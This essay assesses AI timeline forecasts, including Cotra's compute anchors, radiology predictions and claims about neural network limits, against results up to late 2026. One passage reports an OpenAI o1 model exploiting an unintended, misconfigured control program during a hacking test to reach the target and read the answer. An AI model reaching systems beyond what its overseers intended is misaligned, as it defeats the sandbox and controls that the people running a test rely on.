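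Cotra had assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown found for AlexNet, where the compute needed to match its performance halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain per year. Even at the AlexNet rate, total growth would have been only about 4.7-fold. Alexander explains that later research found that the rate of algorithmic progress differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and AlexNet's task had become easy. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would also reach Cotra's cap on their total gain in just over four years for the lifetime anchor and a little over six for the medium-horizon anchor.

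She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that this part relied heavily on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. He also objected that the model treated such rates as fixed numbers instead of ranges, which made its dates look more certain than they were.

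The forecast date depends more on how fast effective compute grows than on the estimate of the brain's computing. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor's median is 3 × 10³⁴, or 10¹¹ times as much. Effective compute would take 20 years to cross that gap if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and about 11 years, until 2031, if it grew 10.7-fold. A 100-fold error in the brain estimate would move the date by less than four years at the slower rate and about two at the faster one.

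Crox made two changes to Davidson's model to get a prediction of human-level AI in 2030, a date Alexander attributes to the corrected growth rates. The faster growth alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That lower requirement comes from a judgement about existing language models, so the 2030 date only weakly supports a calculation that starts from the brain.

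### Cotra's later revisions

Cotra changed her view within two years. In 2022 she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 50% by about 2040. She had been imagining a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. Her most important reason for the change was that she now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest.

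She also decided that the first transformative models might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. And she found that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much compute as her report assumed. None of these changes came from new evidence about the brain. In a later exchange with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, she gave a less demanding milestone than transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032.

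### Comparing the anchors with current models

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much compute the leading models use. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

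Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so we have to convert this figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that put the gain from algorithms at about three- to fourfold a year, and Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put it at about sixfold. Over six years, the lowest and highest of these rates give

10²⁶ × 3⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

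10²⁶ × 6⁶ ≈ 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP

Both results are upper limits, because the models used less than 10²⁶. These limits are above the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ but below the short-horizon anchor's 10³¹ and far below the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴.

Developers have therefore probably passed the middle of the lifetime anchor's range, yet no large economy is growing at close to 30% a year. This makes the anchor's median look too low for transformative AI as Cotra defined it. The evidence is not decisive, because her range covered several orders of magnitude and companies need time to put new models to use.

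The larger anchors have the opposite problem, because models can do a great deal with less compute than they require. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning they complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers.

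Alexander treats these time horizons as a test of Cotra's horizon lengths, and concludes that they rule out the anchor based on seconds. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon length concerns how soon feedback arrives in training. A model could learn from feedback that arrives within minutes and still complete a task that takes a person all day. If so, day-long tasks don't require the medium-horizon anchor's compute, which, in 2020 terms, is at least 6,000 times what these Claude models used. METR's results therefore support the reviewers who thought Cotra's horizons were too long, at least for work that a computer can check.

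Some models by other developers may be larger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have usually been too high, so projections like this may be too high too. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would be equivalent to at most 5 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms, which is above the short-horizon median but only about 1/600 of the medium-horizon median.

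Kaplan's figure also affects how accurate the forecasts look. Growth from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to 10²⁶ in six years is about 2.6-fold a year, close to the 2.8-fold forecast by the models and below the 3.6-fold that Epoch AI measured. If Anthropic is typical, Cotra's forecast of physical compute was nearly right, and almost all of the error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress.

Training compute also doesn't capture everything that has changed in AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which use more compute each time they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Cotra's model did not separately account for the compute used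 in answering.

### How few independent cases there are

| Forecast | Hardware | Ability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Typical storage right; amount needed far too low | Five-minute imitation game: achieved | About 25 years late |
| Moravec, 1988 | Reached early | Human equivalence: not yet | Due about 2028 |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | Speed reached early; memory far short | Simple household robots: partly achieved | At least 16 years late; human level due by 2040 |
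| Kurzweil, 2005 | Supercomputers about right; personal computers far short | Turing test: short version passed | Four years early; long version due by 2029 |
| Legg, 2011 | Continued growth: right | Proto-AGI: nearly achieved; human level: not yet | Over two years late; mean of 2028 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Physical compute about right; algorithms far too slow | Transformative AI: not yet | Median of 2052 looks too late |

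The six forecasts in the table provide much less evidence than six independent ones would. Kurzweil used Moravec's calculation, Legg took his view of growth from Kurzweil, and Cotra relied on Carlsmith, who discussed Moravec's method at length. All the forecasts since 1988 also assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper, so they would all have failed if chip-makers had stopped improving their products in 2005.

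Yudkowsky's essay mentions "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that people always expect strong AI in about thirty years. Cotra's original date fits it exactly. If the rule held in general, later forecasts would give later dates, but forecasts made in 1988, 2005 and 2011 all pointed to 2028 or 2029. People who extend the same curve to similar targets should get similar dates, so these three forecasts count roughly as one, even if human-level AI does arrive in 2028.

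The errors also go in both directions. Turing's game, Moravec's household robots and Legg's proto-AGI all came later than predicted, while Kurzweil's short Turing test came earlier and Cotra's date now looks too late. With so few cases, nobody can say whether forecasts based on the brain tend to be too early or too late.

The record of dated forecasts looks better than it was because people forget the ones that failed. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that people would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. He based his ideas about its design partly on how groups of brain cells might work together. His essay is famous for the idea that such a machine could design better ones, but people seldom mention its failed forecast.

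### Forecasts made in other ways

Brain-based forecasts could have large errors and still be better than the alternatives. Christiano defended the method against Yudkowsky, saying that such forecasts seemed to have done relatively well and that a critic should say which other method would have done better.

Early forecasts that were not based on the brain did badly. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were powerful enough and the field needed only some theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec compared those computers with the nervous system and concluded that they were up to a million times too slow. Comparisons with the brain were most useful to forecasters here, as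 a reason to doubt that human-level AI was close.

A more recent comparison comes from surveys in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Cotra's date of about 2050 was a decade earlier than the researchers' dates at the time, and she revised hers to an earlier one before they did. The survey answers depend heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined answer was 2116.

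*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) scored a different set of forecasts, which covered only 18 months and concerned measures such as test scores and company revenue. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

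Those forecasters erred in the same direction as Cotra without using an estimate of the brain's computing. Her mistake about algorithms therefore seems to be part of a wider tendency in the 2020s to expect too little from AI. Company leaders did best in Todd's comparison, but they could see unreleased models and had a commercial reason to predict fast progress, which happened to be the right prediction in those 18 months.

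## How predictions about particular abilities turned out

A forecast of human-level AI covers so many abilities that it can take decades to check. Predictions about a single ability, such as reading an X-ray, are easier to check, but anyone can discredit either side by picking famous examples. A fair tally should count a prediction only if it was published before the result, names an ability, and rests on a similarity or difference between AI and the brain or mind. This rule excludes some well-known failures, such as Minsky and Papert's wrong guess about networks with several layers, which came from mathematics rather than a comparison with the brain. Most of the remaining predictions meet the conditions only partly.

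### Tasks that take a second

Andrew Ng's rule that AI can probably automate any one-second mental task, now or in the near future, only partly fits this section because he based it on what networks could already do. Ng set no deadline, but *Andrew Ng*, a page in the online archive of failed predictions Boys Who Cried AI, uses 2021 as one and marks the rule wrong because such automation was still "narrow and brittle" that year.

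Some of the best evidence for Ng's rule predates his November 2016 article, so it can't count as a success for the prediction. By 2016 the best networks mislabelled about 4% of ImageNet photographs, down from over 30% in 2010, while a person who had practised the task got about 5% wrong. In October 2016, Microsoft researchers reported that their system transcribed recorded phone calls as accurately as professionals.

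*What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016) offers a better test in its examples of tasks "ripe for automation". One was finding and removing abusive posts. Machines now make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa). Those figures show that the platforms rely on the machines, but not how often the machines are right. Another example was deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. Waymo found that over 57 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than it would expect from human drivers.

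Speech recognition also expanded from clear phone calls to accented and noisy speech. Ng had written that such a system needs tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio, and OpenAI trained its 2022 Whisper model on 680,000. Translation took longer. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system matched professionals at translating Chinese news into English, but the judges had rated one sentence at a time. When Samuel Läubli and colleagues showed professional translators whole articles, the translators preferred the human versions. Ng's rule may cover a short sentence, but keeping names and tone consistent through an article takes more than a second's thought. Language models, which can process the whole article at once, have since closed much of the gap.

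Ng's rule has had exceptions but has held up well, partly because "probably" and "the near future" make it hard to refute. In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that leading general-purpose models often could not tell whether two circles overlapped, which people see at a glance. But a developer could have trained a small network to do this with computer-drawn circles, and Ng said only that somebody could automate such tasks.

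### Reading scans

Geoffrey Hinton made a bolder prediction at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, recalls that he also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. Hinton seems to have relied more on networks' recent success with images than on their likeness to the brain, so his prediction also fits the rule only partly.

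The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found the argument compelling. He now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnosis, which was within Hinton's expertise, from Hinton's advice to stop training people, which depended on many other things.

The first results on diagnosis were encouraging. In 2017 a network called CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Mousa notes that most such tools look for one condition in one type of image, and that their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points when they are used at another hospital. One radiologist described a tool that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

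General-purpose models can attempt any scan, so they are a better test of whether AI can take over reading scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) used 50 difficult cases that an expert can diagnose from the image alone. Qualified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Three months later Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% on the same cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

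The 2026 version of the test has 200 cases and also scores confidence. A confident right answer earns full marks, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Someone who knows half the answers gets 1,000 of the 2,000 points by answering only those cases, but zero if they also answer the rest with full confidence and get them wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, the best model nearly matched the radiologists.

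AI systems still show weaknesses on harder cases. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems on 32 real patients whose scans contained something likely to mislead a reader who relies on pattern matching. They found that the models stop searching once they have found one abnormality. Because the researchers picked cases for this purpose, the result does not show how often the models would fail in routine practice.

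Specialised systems do well at narrower jobs. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes one for prostate cancer that was tested in an international study. Given one scan with cancer and one without, it would rate the scan with cancer as more suspicious 89% of the time. Developers are also trying to combine specialised tools. *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (新智元, 2026) describes a Chinese general-purpose imaging model, published in *Science*, and calls it the first at expert level.

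The most useful evidence comes from a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, in which AI read the mammograms first. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) reports that this approach found 29% more cancers without more false alarms and cut radiologists' reading by 44%. Seven American clinics that adopted an older generation of software around 2000 did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancers. The Swedish result shows that AI can improve the reading of scans in practice, but radiologists still made the final decisions.

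Hinton's five-year date was therefore clearly wrong. His outer limit of ten years, which ran out in autumn 2026, was close to right for accuracy on single images, though the models were still worse at indicating when they might be wrong.

### Radiologists' jobs

The advice to stop training radiologists turned out badly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number working in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

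One reason is that radiologists do much more than interpret images. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that interpretation took up only 36% of their time. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI had taken over all the reading, a hospital would have needed 64% as many radiologist hours for the same number of patients. But the number of cases grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If the other work grew in step, the hospital would have needed 0.64 × 1.25 = 80% as many hours as before, even with the task Hinton had in mind fully automated. The reduction would be larger for the many radiologists who now work remotely and do little except read images.

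Cheaper reading could also create more work. If AI took over the reading, the number of cases would have to rise by about 56% to keep every radiologist busy (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). When American hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, reading became much faster, and the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Rules and insurance protect radiologists' jobs as well. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. Even if Katz is right, the law would keep many radiologists in work, so employment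 figures alone cannot show how well AI reads scans.

Hinton conceded in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he maintained he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That defense is fair for image analysis, but it does not justify his advice to stop training radiologists.

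### Combining familiar ideas

The best-known prediction based on a difference between brains and neural networks is that the networks cannot combine ideas systematically. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They proposed that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that the mind can rearrange. Networks of the time linked units by association, and a researcher could build one that handled only the first thought as easily as one that handled both. A network that thought systematically, as people normally do, would therefore do so only by coincidence.

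The one exception Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed was a network whose units were wired up to run a system of symbols and rules. Such a network might combine ideas systematically, but they thought the symbols would then explain the ability. Their argument is therefore mainly about what explains human thought, and a test score alone could not refute it. Later critics turned it into a prediction about what networks can do. Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, quoted Fodor and Pylyshyn and wrote that "John is father to Mary" is meaningless to networks and that they cannot detect its similarity to "George is father to John".

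For a long time, experiments supported the critics. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to follow simple commands. A network that had learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" correctly followed only about 1% of new commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice".

Five years later the same researchers found a way to train the ability. They gave 25 people a puzzle with invented words. From a few examples, people could work out that "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times", and then answer "dax fep" with three red circles. They were right about 81% of the time. Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on a long series of such puzzles, changing the meanings of the words each time so that the network had to learn to work out new meanings and combine them rather than memorise them. It scored about 82% and made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people.

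The network had no built-in symbols or rules, so a standard design can acquire this ability through training. That is strong evidence against the claim that networks can't combine ideas systematically. It is weaker evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn's own argument, because the network's design did not guarantee the result, and the researchers had to create training tasks that rewarded combining ideas. The network also failed when the right answer was longer than any in its training.

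Tests of large language models have found the same mixture. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity child when given the parent only 33% of the time. This closely resembles the failure that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, since anyone who knows that Mary is Tom's mother knows that Tom is Mary's son. But the same model easily reversed the relation when the fact was in its prompt. It could combine the ideas, but could not reliably retrieve them from its weights in both directions. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems and found that the accuracy of some models fell sharply. Today's models easily pass Tsimenidis's test about fathers.

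### The object on the table

Yann LeCun's prediction about text fits the rule much better. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. He said everyone knows that the object will move too, but no text explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, not even a future "GPT-5000". He named an ability, gave his reason before the result was known, and based it on a difference between people, who have senses, and models that only read.

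GPT-4 answered such questions easily in 2023, and so did smaller models that had learned only from text. Their training data might have included LeCun's example by then, but they could also answer when the object and the surface were different.

LeCun was probably right that few people write down what happens to an object on a moving table, but he was wrong to conclude that text contains no information about it. Stories about waiters with full trays and tea on trains depend on the fact that objects move with whatever they rest on, and a network that has learned this will better predict the next word across thousands of such stories. His wider doubts about physical skill have proved more accurate, since robots have trouble with household objects.

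### Claims about networks of any size

Like some other recent critics, Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that neural networks cannot reach general intelligence "regardless of scale", because they are static approximations of functions and lack "genuine understanding". Bui names no task that a system without this understanding must fail. The prediction could be true, but no result could show that it is false, so it does not qualify for the tally.

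Sublime (2024) argues in *The AI Race* that because a neural network's inputs and outputs have a fixed format, it is "absolutely impossible" for such an AI to connect to systems it was not supposed to connect to. Eight months later, OpenAI reported a counterexample. During a hacking test of its o1 model, the target computer failed to start. The model scanned the computer network, found a misconfigured control program that the testers had not meant to expose, and used it to start the target and read the answer. The model could write only text, but computers accept commands as text, so the fixed format did not limit what it could reach.

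Sublime also wrote that changing a network's inputs means training it again from scratch, but developers had already avoided this. In 2022 DeepMind built Flamingo by adding new layers to an existing language model so that it could process images, leaving the old weights unchanged. Sublime may well be right that repeated rounds of self-training must eventually stop improving a fixed network, but we cannot infer from this how capable the network will be by then.

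Whether AI has reached general intelligence is just as hard to settle from results. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that current systems already have it by reasonable standards. To the objection that AI needs more examples than people do to learn, they replied that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equal who took one. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* includes objections from several philosophers. Daniel Story noted that the comment defines general intelligence by what people can do, then excludes human tasks that need a body. Tim Maudlin argued that a big enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent, so we also need to know how a system produces its answers. Both objections concern the meaning of "intelligence" and don't change the record of how AI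 has done on particular abilities.

### Mathematics and paid work

Two results from late 2026 make broad claims about what networks lack much harder to defend. A proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

where s is a complex number. Mathematicians extend the function to values of s for which this sum does not settle down. The hypothesis says that, apart from a well-understood set, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. The positions of these zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Only sixteen months earlier, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had first reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

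Tsimenidis had written that networks "simply memorize billions of data" and fill in the short gaps between examples. No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so memorization can't explain the result. If the proof counts as filling a very long gap between known theorems, then being able only to fill gaps is not much of a limitation.

Roger Penrose's claim that no program can match mathematicians' understanding also partly meets the conditions for the tally. He could reply that finding a proof is different from understanding it. That would protect his view of the mind, but the ingredient he thinks programs lack would then explain very little of the practice of mathematics.

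The other result concerns paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as building a game, designing a product or animating a video. People compare the agent's work with what a professional delivered, and count it as a success if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11 hours. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

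Sublime had called the AI of 2023 "limited to a narrow range of tasks". A single model that can complete two-fifths of such varied projects is no longer narrow in that sense. The projects also take tens of thousands of times as long as the one second in Ng's rule, so the rule does not set an upper limit on what AI can do.

The index comes closer to measuring a job than a test of reading scans does, because a client pays for the finished project. But the best model still fails at most of the projects, and the index leaves out work that needs repeated conversations with the client or a team. Judging by radiology, that omission could matter a lot. Sublime repeated Hinton's mistake in January 2024 by predicting that language models would probably destroy many office and call-centre jobs within months, despite doubting that networks could become generally intelligent.

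### Who erred more

Critics also made predictions that held up, though few people mention them. One example is Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier to automate than perception and movement. It was partly a description of the machines of 1988, but AI can now help with attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggles with household chores.

| Prediction | Basis | Result by December 2026 |
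|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: movement is harder than reasoning | Difference | Right so far |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988: networks do not combine ideas systematically | Difference | Wrong as a limit on ability; open as an explanation of thought |
| Ng, 2016: one-second tasks | Likeness, in part | Mostly right, but undated |
| Hinton, 2016: AI reads scans better | Likeness, in part | Wrong at five years; close at ten |
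| Hinton, 2016: no need to train radiologists | Likeness, in part | Wrong |
| Tsimenidis, 2020: networks cannot grasp relations | Difference | Wrong |
| LeCun, 2022: text cannot teach that objects move with a table | Difference | Wrong |
| Sublime, 2024: networks cannot reach unintended systems | Difference, in part | Wrong |

The critics in this list were wrong about what machines can do more often than the enthusiasts were. In their worst errors, the critics correctly described something that networks lacked, such as senses or built-in symbols, but assumed that nothing else could serve the same purpose. The enthusiasts' worst error was to treat one task within a job as the whole job.

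The wording of the predictions, though, biases the tally against critics. LeCun said "never", which a single success was enough to disprove and no number of failures could have confirmed. Ng said "the near future", so a failure could always mean that the time had not come yet. A fair comparison would require critics to say what AI will still be unable to do on a given date, and enthusiasts to say what it will do by then.

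People also remember some failed predictions more than others, which adds another bias. Suppose critics and enthusiasts each make 100 predictions, and 10 of the critics' and 30 of the enthusiasts' turn out wrong. People might retell all of the critics' failures, because a machine that does the "impossible" makes a good story, but only one in five of the enthusiasts'. They would then remember 10 failures by critics and 6 by enthusiasts, so the critics would look worse although they were wrong a third as often. An archive of only failed promises about AI has the opposite bias. Most of the predictions in the table are there because they became famous, so they can show how such arguments go wrong but not how often.
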